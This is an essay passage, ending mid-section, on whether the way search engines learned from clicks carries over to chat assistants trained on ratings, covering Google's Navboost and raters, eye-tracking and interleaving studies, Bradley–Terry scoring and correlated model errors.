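# Ranked search results and single AI answers: do lessons from search clicks carry over to chat assistants?

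## How search engines and chat assistants learn from their users

A web search engine answers a query with a ranked list of pages written by other people. A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, answers with text that a language model writes, sometimes after searching the web. Providers of both can record what users do next. A search company can log which link someone clicked and how soon they returned to the list. An assistant's provider can log a thumbs-up, a complaint in the next message, or a return visit the following day. A *usage signal* is anything users do that a provider can record and learn from.

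Search engines improved over two decades partly by learning from users' clicks. Some people expect assistants to improve the same way, because more than a billion people now use AI and training on all that usage should make assistants more accurate. Whether they are right depends on what search engines learned from clicks, and on whether assistants can learn the same thing from ratings or follow-up messages.

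### One question, two systems

Suppose someone who plans to cook on a mountain wants to know at what temperature water boils at 3,000 metres. (The answer is about 90 °C.)

Before a query arrives, a search engine builds an index that lists the pages on which each word occurs. Pandu Nayak, who runs search quality at Google, described the next steps when he testified in the US government's antitrust case against the company (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). The engine finds the pages that appear on the lists for all the words in the query. A simple match can yield ten million pages, so the engine sorts its lists to put likely good pages early and stops once it has tens of thousands. It cuts these to several hundred using ranking signals, each a number that measures one thing about a page or its fit to the query. Machine-learning models then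 adjust the scores near the top. One of them, RankBrain, takes so much computing power that the engine applies it to only 20 or 30 pages.

The *ranker* is the part of the system that puts the pages in order. The user sees its output as a *results page*, typically ten or so links with titles and short extracts. Our cook reads the titles, clicks the third link, stays a minute and does not return to the results page. Google logs the click. The next time somebody asks about boiling water at altitude, that page is slightly more likely to rank second.

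Now the cook puts the same question to a chat assistant. The model may answer from what it learned in training, or it may search first. *NExT-Search* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a system that searches breaks a complicated question into simpler ones, retrieves short passages for each instead of whole pages, and has a language model merge the passages into one reply, with or without citations. The cook reads "about 90 °C" and may then press thumbs up or down or type another message, but quite often there is nothing more to log.

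The provider can turn such records into training data. Commonly, it trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher on that prediction. Training on the cook's thumbs-up changes the model that writes every later answer, on any subject, whereas a click on the third link only moves one page on lists for similar queries. The feedback is also coarser than a click, since a thumbs-down on the whole reply doesn't show which stage went wrong. Dai and colleagues argue that this breaks the loop that improved web search.

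Google's *AI Overview*, introduced in 2024, combines ranked results with a single AI answer. For some queries, a language model condenses the results that the ranker fetches into a short summary, which Google shows above the ordinary links. A user can click a source attached to the summary, click a link in the list below, or take the summary's answer and leave without clicking.

### The argument from search

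Written out in steps, the case for optimism runs as follows.

1. Users favour what serves them. They click it, stay with it, rate it well and come back.
2. Search engines learned from this behaviour and improved.
3. Chat assistants resemble search engines in the respects that made this possible.
4. So training on usage will reward accurate answers, and assistants will become more accurate.

This argument by analogy is reasonable on its face, but it mentions accuracy only in its last line. The first premise is about what serves users and the second is about improvement, and both could be true even if clicks never separated true pages from false ones. To reach its conclusion, the argument also needs the premise that what users favour is mostly correct.

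The third premise matters most, and whether it holds depends on the particular differences between ranking pages and writing an answer. The second premise is roughly true, but the short version, that people clicked and search got good, leaves out much of how Google improved its results.

### What Google took from clicks

The best evidence comes from the same antitrust case, which put internal slides and engineers' testimony on the public record. The court ruled against Google in August 2024. Both sides appealed, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they jointly asked for oral argument as soon as December 9, 2026. The parties were fighting over whether Google's volume of user data shut out its rivals, so the government had reason to emphasize the role of clicks and Google had reason to downplay it. Documents that Google's engineers wrote for each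 other therefore deserve more weight than what either side said in court.

"We do not understand documents. We fake it," the engineer Eric Lehman told colleagues in slides that became a trial exhibit, Google (2023). He explained that Google hardly looked at documents and instead relied on people's reactions to them. If the reaction to a page was positive, Google took the page to be good, and if it was negative, probably bad. Each searcher benefited from the reactions of earlier ones and left reactions behind for the next. Lehman called this account grossly simplified. Another internal Google deck applied the idea to the design of the results page. It described the ten blue links as an implicit question to the user, "Which result is best?", the titles and extracts as the background needed to answer it, and the click as the answer.

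Navboost, the system that stored these answers, is essentially a large table that counts how often users clicked each page for each query. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that it holds the past 13 months of clicks, with separate data for different locations and for phones and desktop computers. A government lawyer read out an internal newsletter from 2014 with an example of why the separation matters. Desktop users who typed "Norton Pub" were looking for a publishing company, while mobile users wanted a pub. The results mobile users clicked most were about a pub in Rochester, New York, which didn't help people searching from other cities.

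In that case, Google learned from the clicks what people meant by their words. That information is valuable and hard to get any other way, but it doesn't show whether a page is true.

Nayak also insisted several times that Navboost was only one factor, partly because many pages have no clicks. *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) describes the other factors more fully. It consists of unsworn notes of a conversation between an expert witness and the engineer Hyung-Jin Kim. Kim named three basic signals: anchors (links from other pages), body (the words on the page) and clicks, which historically meant how long a user stayed on a page before returning to the results. Together they produce a score for how well a page fits a query. Google keeps a separate score for quality, which Kim described as trustworthiness. This score depends mostly on the site and changes little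 from query to query. One of its inputs is PageRank, the link-based measure on which Google was founded, which here measures how far a page is from a known good source.

Google scored a page's relevance separately from its trustworthiness, and used clicks mostly to score relevance. A link comes from someone who runs a website and chose to point to another page, perhaps after reading it with some care, so it is not a usage signal.

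People also learned to manipulate links. Advertisers built content farms, huge sites of worthless articles written to attract search traffic and show ads. According to Kim, the farms paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands of articles on each topic. Around that time, Kim started Google's page quality team to work out which sources had authority.

Google also pays about 16,000 raters around the world to score how well results answer sample queries. Following a long public handbook, they look for reliable sources as well as relevant ones. Google combines their scores into a measure called information satisfaction, or IS. Nayak agreed in court that IS, rather than any count of clicks, is the company's main measure of search quality. Google can reuse the scores to test changes to its ranker. An engineer changes the ranker and reruns a set of, say, 15,000 queries whose results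 have already been scored, and raters then score only the results that none of them has seen. One chart in evidence showed a total of 616,386 such experiments.

Raters also shape the ranker directly. Google trains RankBrain on clicks and queries, then fine-tunes it on rater scores. Nayak said Google cannot train the model on rater scores alone. Google also uses clicks to test rankers, by interleaving results from two of them in one list and seeing whose results people choose.

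Google has billions of clicks, but Nayak's main reason for not simply relying on them was clickbait. People click lurid headlines out of curiosity. When Google made small improvements in page quality, its live experiments tended to show slightly worse results, because users kept looking for the clickbait it had demoted. Another set of unsworn notes, *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), describes clicks as easy to manipulate and "a poor proxy for enhancing user experience". By then Google was resisting a proposal to make it share click data with competitors, so it had a motive to understate the value of clicks. It had less of a motive in *Ranking for Research*, an internal talk for researchers, which reached much the same conclusion: "The association between observed user behavior and search result quality is tenuous."

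Raters can still be wrong. According to a slide quoted at the trial, a user may have years of experience with a topic that a rater has only a few minutes to grasp. But Nayak said that people generally used search more when IS went up, which suggests that raters and users want broadly similar things over the long run, even where clicks and quality diverge in the short run.

The second premise holds with a qualification. Search engines learned from their users and improved, but Google also used links and paid thousands of people to assess reliability. The history of search is therefore poor evidence of what usage signals achieve without such help.

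### Relevance, satisfaction and correctness

"Good result" can mean at least three things, and the argument from search shifts between these meanings. *Relevance* is how well a page or answer fits what the user asked about, whether or not it is true. *Satisfaction* is the user's judgment, which can be mistaken, that the need was met. *Correctness* is whether the page or answer is true.

A page titled "Boiling point of water at 3,000 metres" can be perfectly relevant to a cook's search and still give the wrong figure, such as 96 °C. The cook who notes down the number and closes the tab is satisfied, and nothing in Google's log marks the number as wrong. A textbook chapter on vapour pressure is entirely correct but of little use to someone cooking lentils.

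News reports revealed that Google's top result for the query "did the Holocaust occur" was a page by a Holocaust denier. Such a page matches the query closely, probably more closely than most histories of the period, which don't discuss whether the events took place. *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* lists this among the failures that led Google to change its ranking, in this case to put reliable pages first.

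The Google researchers' talk lists eighteen aspects of search quality, with relevance, page quality, popularity and authority as separate items, but it does not list accuracy. The closest items are authority and page quality, which are mainly judgments about the source. Judging the source makes sense when someone else wrote the page, but an assistant's answer has no outside author whose reputation could replace checking the answer itself.

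User satisfaction can also be mistaken for accuracy in evidence about newer products. Google executives told the court in 2025 that people who use AI Overviews search more and are more satisfied with their results. That may well be true, but both are evidence of accuracy only to the extent that users can tell whether the summaries are correct.

### How closely a signal follows correctness

That extent can be a number. Take any favourable signal, say a thumbs-up, and ask how often it follows correct answers and how often it follows incorrect ones. The gap is the signal's *correctness-sensitivity*:

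correctness-sensitivity = P(signal | correct) − P(signal | incorrect)

Here P(signal | correct) is the share of correct answers that get a thumbs-up, and P(signal | incorrect) is the share of incorrect answers that do. A value of 1 would mean that users approve every correct answer and no incorrect one. At 0, users approve correct and incorrect answers at the same rate, so a thumbs-up gives no information about whether an answer is correct. Below 0, they approve incorrect answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

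A second figure comes from dividing instead of subtracting:

likelihood ratio = P(signal | correct) ÷ P(signal | incorrect)

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is correct, once the signal has arrived, are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio.

A hypothetical example shows how much the link between user feedback and correctness can matter. An assistant gives 1,000 answers, 800 correct and 200 wrong. In the first case, users give a good rating to 80% of the correct answers and 70% of the wrong ones, because the wrong ones are fluent and most people can't check them quickly. In the second, a positive signal follows 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones.

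| | Signal at 80% and 70% | Signal at 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable signals after correct answers | 640 of 800 | 720 of 800 |
| Favourable signals after wrong answers | 140 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Correctness-sensitivity | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.14 | 9 |
| Share correct among favoured answers | 82% | 97% |
| Share correct among the rest | 73% | 31% |

Before any signal arrives, an answer has an 80% chance of being correct, or odds of 4 to 1. The weak thumbs-up rating multiplies those odds by 1.14, to about 4.6 to 1, which raises the chance by only two percentage points, to 82%. The sharp signal raises the odds from 4 to 1 to 36 to 1, or 97%. An answer without the sharp signal is more likely wrong than right, while an answer without a thumbs-up is still correct 73% of the time.

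In the first case, 78% of all the answers got a good rating, compared with 74% in the second, even though the signal in the first case is less informative.

The two measures do different jobs. Suppose that users write a warm message of thanks after 2% of correct answers and 0.2% of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 10, so a single message is strong evidence about the answer it follows, but the correctness-sensitivity is under 0.02 and the messages barely register in any average. For a company that compares versions of its product by average approval, the difference is the figure to watch, because

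approval rate = P(signal | incorrect) + correctness-sensitivity × accuracy

A rise in accuracy from 80% to 90% halves the number of errors. It raises approval from 78% to 79% with the weak rating, and from 74% to 82% with the sharp signal.

### Noise and bias

One could reply that a weak signal is good enough if there is enough of it. A one-point difference in approval is small, but a product with millions of users can measure it. Google reasoned this way about search. The slide that describes the link between behaviour and quality as tenuous also says that the company needs lots of traffic to draw conclusions.

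The reply holds for *noise*, meaning errors that fall in either direction by chance. Some people press the wrong button or are in a bad mood. Chance will typically move an approval rate of about 80% by four percentage points with 100 ratings, but by only 0.04 of a point with a million. Eventually, more data adds little. In 2017 Google cut the click history Navboost uses from 18 months to 13 and, according to Nayak, saw no meaningful change in quality.

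*Bias* is error that is consistently in the same direction, and collecting more ratings does not reduce it. Suppose one version of an assistant is correct 80% of the time and a second is correct 70% of the time, but the second writes in a warmer and more confident style, which adds five percentage points to its approval whether or not the answer is correct. With the weak rating, the first version gets 78% approval and the second gets 82%. After 100 ratings of each version, the company might be unsure which one users prefer, but after a million it will be certain that they prefer the second and will ship it, even though it is less accurate.

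With the sharp signal and the same five-point bonus for style, the more accurate version wins by 74% to 71%. In general, approval picks the more accurate version only when

correctness-sensitivity × gap in accuracy > advantage from everything else

With the weak rating, an advantage of less than one point from style, length, flattery or anything else that pleases people is enough to cancel out a ten-point gap in accuracy. With the sharp signal, it takes an advantage of nearly eight points. Neither threshold depends on the number of users.

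Search had biases of this kind as well. An early Google signal divided the number of clicks on a link by the number of times Google showed it. Because people click higher links more, the signal favoured links that were already at the top, and extra clicks would only have entrenched the existing order. An engineer had to notice the problem and build a version that corrected for position. Such problems are easier to notice with a second measurement that has different faults, which Google had in its raters' judgments.

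## Choosing among several results and judging one answer

A results page shows about ten links at once, so someone who clicks one has usually looked at others and passed them over. Much of what a search engine can learn from a click comes from those skipped links. A chat assistant normally shows one answer, which the user can accept or not, so the log contains no other answer that the user passed over.

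### What a skipped link reveals

Take a page of seven links on which someone clicks the first, third and fifth. The obvious reading is that links 1, 3 and 5 are good. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, tested a more careful reading, in which a click counts only against unclicked links higher up the page. People tend to read the list from the top, so whoever clicked link 3 had probably seen link 2 and decided against it. The rule gives three preferences:

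- link 3 over link 2
- link 5 over link 2
- link 5 over link 4

We can't infer anything about link 1, which had no link above it, or about links 6 and 7, which the user may never have seen. Each preference ranks a lower link above a higher one, which is useful for training because it contradicts the engine's existing order. The opposite rule, which prefers a clicked link to the unclicked link just below it, always confirms the existing order. Joachims and colleagues calculated that this rule would agree with human judges 62.4% of the time even if users blindly clicked the top link on every page.

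The rule only makes sense if people saw the results they skipped, so the researchers tracked their eye movements. They asked 34 Cornell University undergraduates to use Google for ten tasks, such as finding who discovered the first modern antibiotic, and got usable recordings from 29. Before clicking the third link, students had looked at the second extract 83% of the time and the first 74%. They looked at the extract just below a clicked link only about half the time, which is why the rule excludes it.

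A second group of 22 students did the same tasks. Without telling them, the researchers showed some students Google's normal order, some the top two results swapped, and some the whole list reversed. When asked afterwards, none had suspected anything. Separate judges then ordered the results by relevance, and the researchers counted how often a preference inferred from clicks matched the judges' preference.

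In the first group, the clicks matched the judges' ratings 80.8% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time, so the clicks were fairly close to a second judge's ratings. Those judges saw only titles and extracts. For the second group, judges rated the extracts and, separately, the full pages. The clicks matched 83.1% of the judgments of extracts and 78.2% of the judgments of pages. The difference is small but in the expected direction, because people choose a link by its extract and some pages are worse than their extracts suggest.

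All these judges ordered extracts by how promising each looked for finding information relevant to the question. Nobody checked whether the pages were correct, so the 80.8% figure does not measure sensitivity to correctness. It is good evidence that people who can see several results can tell which fits their question better, but it does not show whether they can tell which is true.

### Trust and surroundings

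Joachims and colleagues also found two reasons not to treat each click as a vote for the page.

They call the first *trust bias*. Students looked at the top two extracts about equally often but clicked the first far more. When the researchers swapped the top two results, students clicked only the first link 10 times and only the second link 7 times on pages where judges considered the second extract more relevant. When the first extract was more relevant, the split was 15 to 1. Relevance clearly mattered, but being first often outweighed it. The researchers suggest that students trusted Google to have put the best result on top. Trust is therefore one source of position bias, the tendency to click higher-placed results regardless of their quality. Another is that people often don't look further down.

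The second reason is *quality-of-context bias*. When the results were reversed, students still clicked, but on less relevant links. On a scale where 1 is the most relevant result on the page, the average clicked link ranked 2.10 in the normal order and 2.45 in the reversed order. People choose the best of the results they notice, so a click on a page of poor results may mean only that the others looked worse.

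A single answer avoids part of this problem. Every answer appears in the same place, so position can't favour one over another, and in that respect an approval rate is less biased than a raw count of clicks. But someone who trusts the assistant may still accept a wrong answer that they would have questioned in a stranger's blog post, which raises the approval rate for incorrect answers and so lowers correctness-sensitivity. Search users can show that they disagree with the engine's ranking by clicking a lower link, but an assistant's user has no other answer to choose.

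If users judge chat answers by comparison, as they do search links, they would compare each answer with what they have come to expect from assistants. Approval might then fall by less than quality if all of an assistant's answers became somewhat worse together.

In one respect, an assistant's user is better placed to judge than a searcher, because the user can read the whole answer before giving a thumbs-up, while the searcher clicks on a result before reading the page.

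### Comparing from memory

People often search several times for the same thing. The students in the second group made an average of 2.2 queries per question, so Joachims and colleagues could test whether a result clicked on a later results page was better than one skipped on an earlier page. The table gives the share of inferred preferences that matched the judges' ratings of extracts.

| Inferred preference | Normal order | Top two swapped | Reversed order |
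|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked link over a skipped link above it, same page | 88.0% | 79.6% | 83.0% |
| Clicked link over a link skipped on an earlier page | 84.5% | 71.1% | 54.6% |
| Clicked link over the top two links of an earlier page with no clicks | 88.9% | 80.0% | 86.8% |

Within one page, the inference still holds when the list is reversed. Across pages, its accuracy in the reversed condition falls to 54.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The authors suspect this is because the earlier links are no longer on the screen when the student makes the later choice, and people compare less well from memory. They did not test this directly. The samples are also small, and the 54.6% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

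If the conjecture is right, it is a problem for ratings of single answers, because people who compare today's answer with last week's, or one assistant with another they used at work, nearly always do so from memory.

The bottom row of the table is more encouraging. About 40% of the second group's queries got no clicks. When a student clicked nothing, reworded the query and then clicked a result, that result was better than the top two links on the original query's results page about 84% of the time across all conditions. The paper's example is someone who types "oed", clicks nothing, then types "oxford english dictionary" and clicks a result. The engine can learn that the clicked page is also a good result for "oed", even if "oed" doesn't appear on it.

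Some of that 84% probably reflects better queries more than good choices about which results to click. Google's top result for a later query was more relevant than its top result for an earlier one 69% of the time, regardless of what students clicked.

The nearest equivalent in chat is a user who passes over one answer, rephrases the question and accepts the next answer. A provider could reasonably infer that the second answer was better, even though the user never saw the two side by side. But while a searcher can see at a glance that ten extracts are about the wrong thing, a chat user can reject an answer as false only after noticing the error. Our cook has no reason to ask again after getting a fluent but wrong answer of 96 °C. I expect this signal to be good for finding answers that missed the point and much worse for finding factual errors.

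### Testing two rankers in one list

In *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?* (2008), Filip Radlinski, Madhu Kurup and Thorsten Joachims studied how well clicks show whether a new ranker is better than an old one, using the search engine of a large online archive of scientific papers. They tried eight absolute measures, each calculated for one ranker at a time, including the number of clicks, how often people reworded their queries and how often they left without clicking. None of the eight reliably tracked ranking quality with the amount of data they had, even when the differences in quality were large. Clicks did reliably show which ranker was better when the two rankers' results were interleaved in one list.

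According to *Testing rankers by interleaving search results* (2008), a blog post about the paper, the main explanation is that interleaving gives searchers an easier task, because they only have to express a preference between two rankers. The researchers took the idea from sensory analysis, the field that runs taste tests. Most people can say which of two drinks is sweeter more reliably than they can rate the sweetness of one.

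Radlinski and Craswell (2010), in *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics*, describe a version called team-draft interleaving, after the way two captains pick sides for a friendly game:

1. Rankers A and B each order the results for the user's query.
2. A coin toss decides which ranker picks first. That ranker puts its top result on a combined list.
3. The other ranker adds its highest result that is not yet on the list.
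4. The two rankers repeat the toss and the two picks until the list is long enough.
5. The user sees one ordinary list, and the engine counts how many different results the user clicked from each ranker's picks.
6. The ranker with more clicked results wins that search. Ties don't count.

Suppose ranker A orders four pages P, Q, R, S and ranker B orders them Q, T, P, U. B wins the coin toss and picks Q, then A picks P. A wins the next toss and picks R, because P and Q are already taken, then B picks T. The user sees Q, P, R, T. If the user clicks only T, B wins the comparison.

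The coin tosses give both rankers the same chance of the higher positions, so position bias favours neither on average. The same person also sees both rankers' picks at the same time and in the same list, so trust in the engine and the quality of the surrounding results affect both alike.

Radlinski and Craswell tested interleaving on five pairs of rankers from a large commercial search engine, collecting about 220,000 searches with clicks for each pair. For very small differences in quality, interleaving over 50,000 such searches was about as reliable as having trained judges rate the results of 5,000 queries, and clicks are much cheaper than judges. The two methods also tended to agree about which ranker was better. *Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation* extended the evidence to two major commercial search engines and a system for scientific literature. Amazon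 later adapted interleaving for product search, and *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports consistent conclusions over billions of queries.

Interleaving probably provides the strongest case for learning from users at scale. But Radlinski and Craswell's judges, like those in the eye-tracking study, rated relevance, so the clicks and judges agreed about how well results matched the query.

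### What chat offers instead

Two answers can't be mixed in one list this way. Half of one answer joined to half of another would often make no sense, and if a reader liked the result, that wouldn't show which model they preferred. Providers have three alternatives.

One is a randomised test, in which the provider gives some users the old version of the assistant and others the new one, then compares average ratings or return visits between the groups. The advantage is that people use the product normally. But each person sees only one version, so the comparison rests on absolute measures of the kind that failed in 2008. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users has far more data than the archive of scientific papers did, but the extra data only reduces noise and doesn't correct bias.

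Another is the button that asks for a new answer to the same question. If the user keeps the second answer, the provider can infer that they preferred it. But most people who press the button already disliked the first answer, and our cook, who was satisfied with 96 °C, never presses it.

The third is to show two answers side by side and ask which is better, as Search Arena does on a public website for assistants that search the web. Users can again compare an answer with a visible alternative, and the provider can randomise which answer goes on the left. Radlinski and Craswell noted a drawback when they discussed the same design for search rankings: it needs a special display, so people are not in a natural setting. Unlike interleaving, it also requires extra effort from users. It interrupts people who wanted one answer by giving them two to read, and some will presumably pick the shorter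 one to save time.

Providers usually turn such votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each competitor has a score *s*, and the chance that A beats B depends on the two scores:

P(A beats B) = e^(s_A) ÷ (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores give each competitor a 50% chance of winning a vote. A lead of 1 gives the higher scorer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The competitors are whole models on a leaderboard and individual answers in training, where a second model learns to predict each answer's score from its text.

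The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. The votes can therefore show that one answer is better than another, but not that either is good. If both answers to the cook's question are wrong, one still wins, and training then makes the assistant more likely to write answers like it. A "both are bad" button helps only if the user can tell that both are bad.

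We can split an answer's score into a bonus for being correct and an amount for everything else, such as tone, length and layout. When both answers are correct or both are wrong, the bonus makes no difference and the vote depends only on everything else. The vote therefore carries information about correctness only when exactly one answer is right.

### When both answers make the same mistake

Suppose each of two answers is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, only the first is right in 16% of pairs and only the second in another 16%, so exactly one is right in 32%.

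Errors are not independent if some questions trip up both models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two models that judge the same false claims, and the same arithmetic applies to answers:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when two equally accurate models fail on exactly the same questions. With both error rates at 20%, the formula reduces to 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The share of pairs with exactly one right answer is then 0.32 × (1 − ρ), or 8% at a correlation of 0.75.

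Measured correlations between different models are lower than 0.75 but well above zero. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mixture of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and 0.38 on a harder exam. For models from the same family, the averages were 0.53 and 0.40 respectively. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The average correlation was 0.39, with pairs ranging from 0.16 to 0.60.

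Putting these correlations into the formula, and keeping both answers at 80% accuracy, gives the following rounded figures.

| Correlation between errors | Both right | Exactly one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| 0.39 (Kohli, different models) | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.46 (Chen, mixed questions) | 71% | 17% | 11% |
| 0.53 (Chen, same family, mixed questions) | 72% | 15% | 12% |
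| 0.75 (illustration) | 76% | 8% | 16% |

The same-family row is probably the most relevant for a provider that compares two versions of its own assistant. Two answers from a single model may be even more alike. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used data from a graduate computer science course whose participants drew 50 answers to each question from versions of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. On graduate-level science questions with four options, the full-size model gave its most common choice in 89% of its answers on average, so two answers drawn at random would pick the same option at least 79% of the time. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the shared choice was wrong in 48% of cases.

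Regenerated answers varied much more on competition mathematics, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. The most common answer made up only 46% of the total, so a user who asked twice would often have seen two different numbers and known that at least one was wrong. Ding measured agreement, which can't be converted directly into a correlation between errors, so 0.75 only illustrates what regenerated answers might be like.

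Informative pairs become rarer as models improve. At 90% accuracy and a correlation of 0.53, exactly one answer is right in only 8.5% of pairs. The correlation may also rise with accuracy. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that more accurate ones were more likely to share their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

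The damage depends on how the provider uses the votes. The first use is training. If errors are independent, 32 of 100 pairs have exactly one right answer. If users pick the right answer in such pairs 75% of the time, it gets 24 votes and the wrong one gets 8, a surplus of 16. At an error correlation of 0.75, only 8 pairs have exactly one right answer, the votes split 6 to 2, and the surplus is 4. From the other 92 votes, the model learns what people like in an answer apart from its correctness. Collecting four times as many votes would restore the surplus of 16 but also quadruple the votes about style.

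Shared errors do less harm when comparing two versions of an assistant. If one is right 80% of the time, the other 70%, and their errors are independent, only the first is right in 24% of pairs of answers and only the second in 14%. With a correlation of 0.5, those figures fall to about 15% and 5%. The gap is 10 points in both cases because it always equals the gap in accuracy, so shared errors don't erase the better version's lead. But the share of pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong rises from 62% to 80%. Correctness can't decide the choice in those pairs, so a less accurate but more charming version has more opportunity to win.

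### Whether more alternatives help

Visible alternatives can also help the user directly. A cook who sees 90 °C in one answer and 96 °C in another knows that at least one is wrong and can look further. Agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because models can make the same mistake. On one set of four-option questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. At that rate, with 80% accuracy and Chen's correlation of 0.46, two answers that agree would be right about 91% of the time, compared with 98% if errors were independent.

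Adding more models provides little extra information. Kohli calculated that the nine models carried about as much information as two independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Choosing models from different companies helps somewhat. Gorbett and colleagues found that this lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. They took these figures from classifiers that read the models' internal activity, so the numbers for written answers may differ. Instead of choosing different models, a provider might do better to choose which pairs of answers to show, using software to find two that state different facts and asking users to vote only on those.

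Websites copy from one another, so ten links don't necessarily provide ten independent pieces of evidence either. Someone who finds 96 °C on three websites may be seeing copies of the same mistake. Radlinski and Craswell had to change team-draft interleaving to skip any result very similar to one already on the list, because two rankers could each return a different copy of the same page. Near-identical pages were evidently common enough to disturb an experiment, but this doesn't measure how often pages repeat each other's errors. It is still unknown whether a results page offers more independent evidence than two AI answers, and the answer surely varies by topic.

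Seeing several answers helps most when the reader can recognise the right one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice legal questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and a lawyer who knew the subject could have picked out its answer. Someone who followed the majority vote of all 15 would have been right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

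## Requests whose outcome the user can check

Users can sometimes tell from a single result whether it is right. Someone who searches for "Greyhound Bus" and lands on the site of a dog rescue charity knows that the engine got it wrong. But a cook who reads the false claim that water boils at 96 °C at 3,000 metres can't tell from the answer alone that it is wrong. How well usage signals track correctness therefore depends heavily on what people ask for, and they ask assistants for different things than they ask search engines.

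### What people search for

Andrei Broder, in *A taxonomy of web search* (2002), sorted searches by what the person wants to do:

- A *navigational* query aims at one particular site that the person already has in mind, such as "Greyhound Bus".
- An *informational* query looks for something that one or more pages may state, such as "Scoville heat units".
- A *transactional* query looks for a site on which to do something, for example shop, download a file or find a map.

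Broder estimated the share of each query type twice, both times with users of AltaVista, an early search engine. A pop-up survey in 2001 produced 3,190 usable answers, though only about one in ten people who saw it replied. Broder also read 400 queries from a day's log and inferred what each person wanted, but warned that such inference is "usually a wild guess". Jansen, Booth and Spink later used software to classify more than 1.5 million logged queries and found that over 80% were informational (*Determining the informational, navigational, and transactional intent of Web queries*, 2008). A report on the study by the marketing blog Driving Forward, *80% of Web Search Queries are Informational*, gives the navigational and transactional shares as about 10% each.

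| | Navigational | Informational | Transactional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broder, survey | 24.5% | about 39% | about 36% |
| Broder, 400 logged queries | 20% | 48% | 30% |
| Jansen and colleagues, 1.5 million logged queries | about 10% | about 80% | about 10% |

The studies disagree partly because they define transactional searches differently. Broder counted downloads as transactional, and 23% of the survey's respondents wanted to download something, whereas Driving Forward describes the later study's category as searches related to buying. Software that works only from the words may also miss that someone who types a company's name wants its home page. Somewhere between a tenth and a quarter of searches were navigational, but all these figures are old, so they are better read as a range than as a current estimate.

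### Why a navigational click is close to a test

Suppose someone types "haaretz", the name of an Israeli newspaper.

1. The person knows what they want before any results appear.
2. There is usually only one right result. Broder allows for variants, here the Hebrew edition and two addresses for the English one, and for a list of Israeli newspapers as a poor second best.
3. The person clicks, and the page that opens either is the newspaper or isn't. Recognising it takes a second or two and no expertise.
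4. If the page is wrong, the person goes back and tries another link or other words, because they still want the newspaper.
5. The engine logs either a click that ended the search or a click followed by another attempt.

Nearly everyone makes this check, since people can hardly arrive at a site without seeing it, and the log records the result within seconds. Probably nothing else people do on a results page has a higher correctness-sensitivity.

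Someone other than the user can usually check the outcome too. In *Evaluating the retrieval effectiveness of Web search engines* (2014), a research assistant marked the first result from Google and from Bing as correct or incorrect for 1,000 navigational queries, without knowing which engine had returned it. This method wouldn't work for a query like "cars", which has no single correct result.

The test can fail. A convincing copy of a bank's login page passes step 3. People who type the same words may also want different things, as the phone users looking for a Norton Pub in different cities did, in which case the most clicked result is right only for the largest group.

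A more important limit is that the click shows only whether the engine returned the site the person wanted, not whether the newspaper's articles are true. For a navigational query, any result that is relevant in this sense is also correct.

### What query type added at Google

Google researchers Scott Huffman and Michael Hochster found that navigational queries needed separate treatment. Their 2007 paper, *How well does result relevance predict session satisfaction?*, examined how closely a simple relevance score tracks user satisfaction. According to Sirotkin's *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2012), the researchers randomly selected 200 queries that people had typed into Google, and raters worked out what each person had probably wanted and what type of query it was. One group of raters then took on that need, started from Google's results for the original query, searched until they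 were done and reported how satisfied they were. A second group graded the relevance of the first three results.

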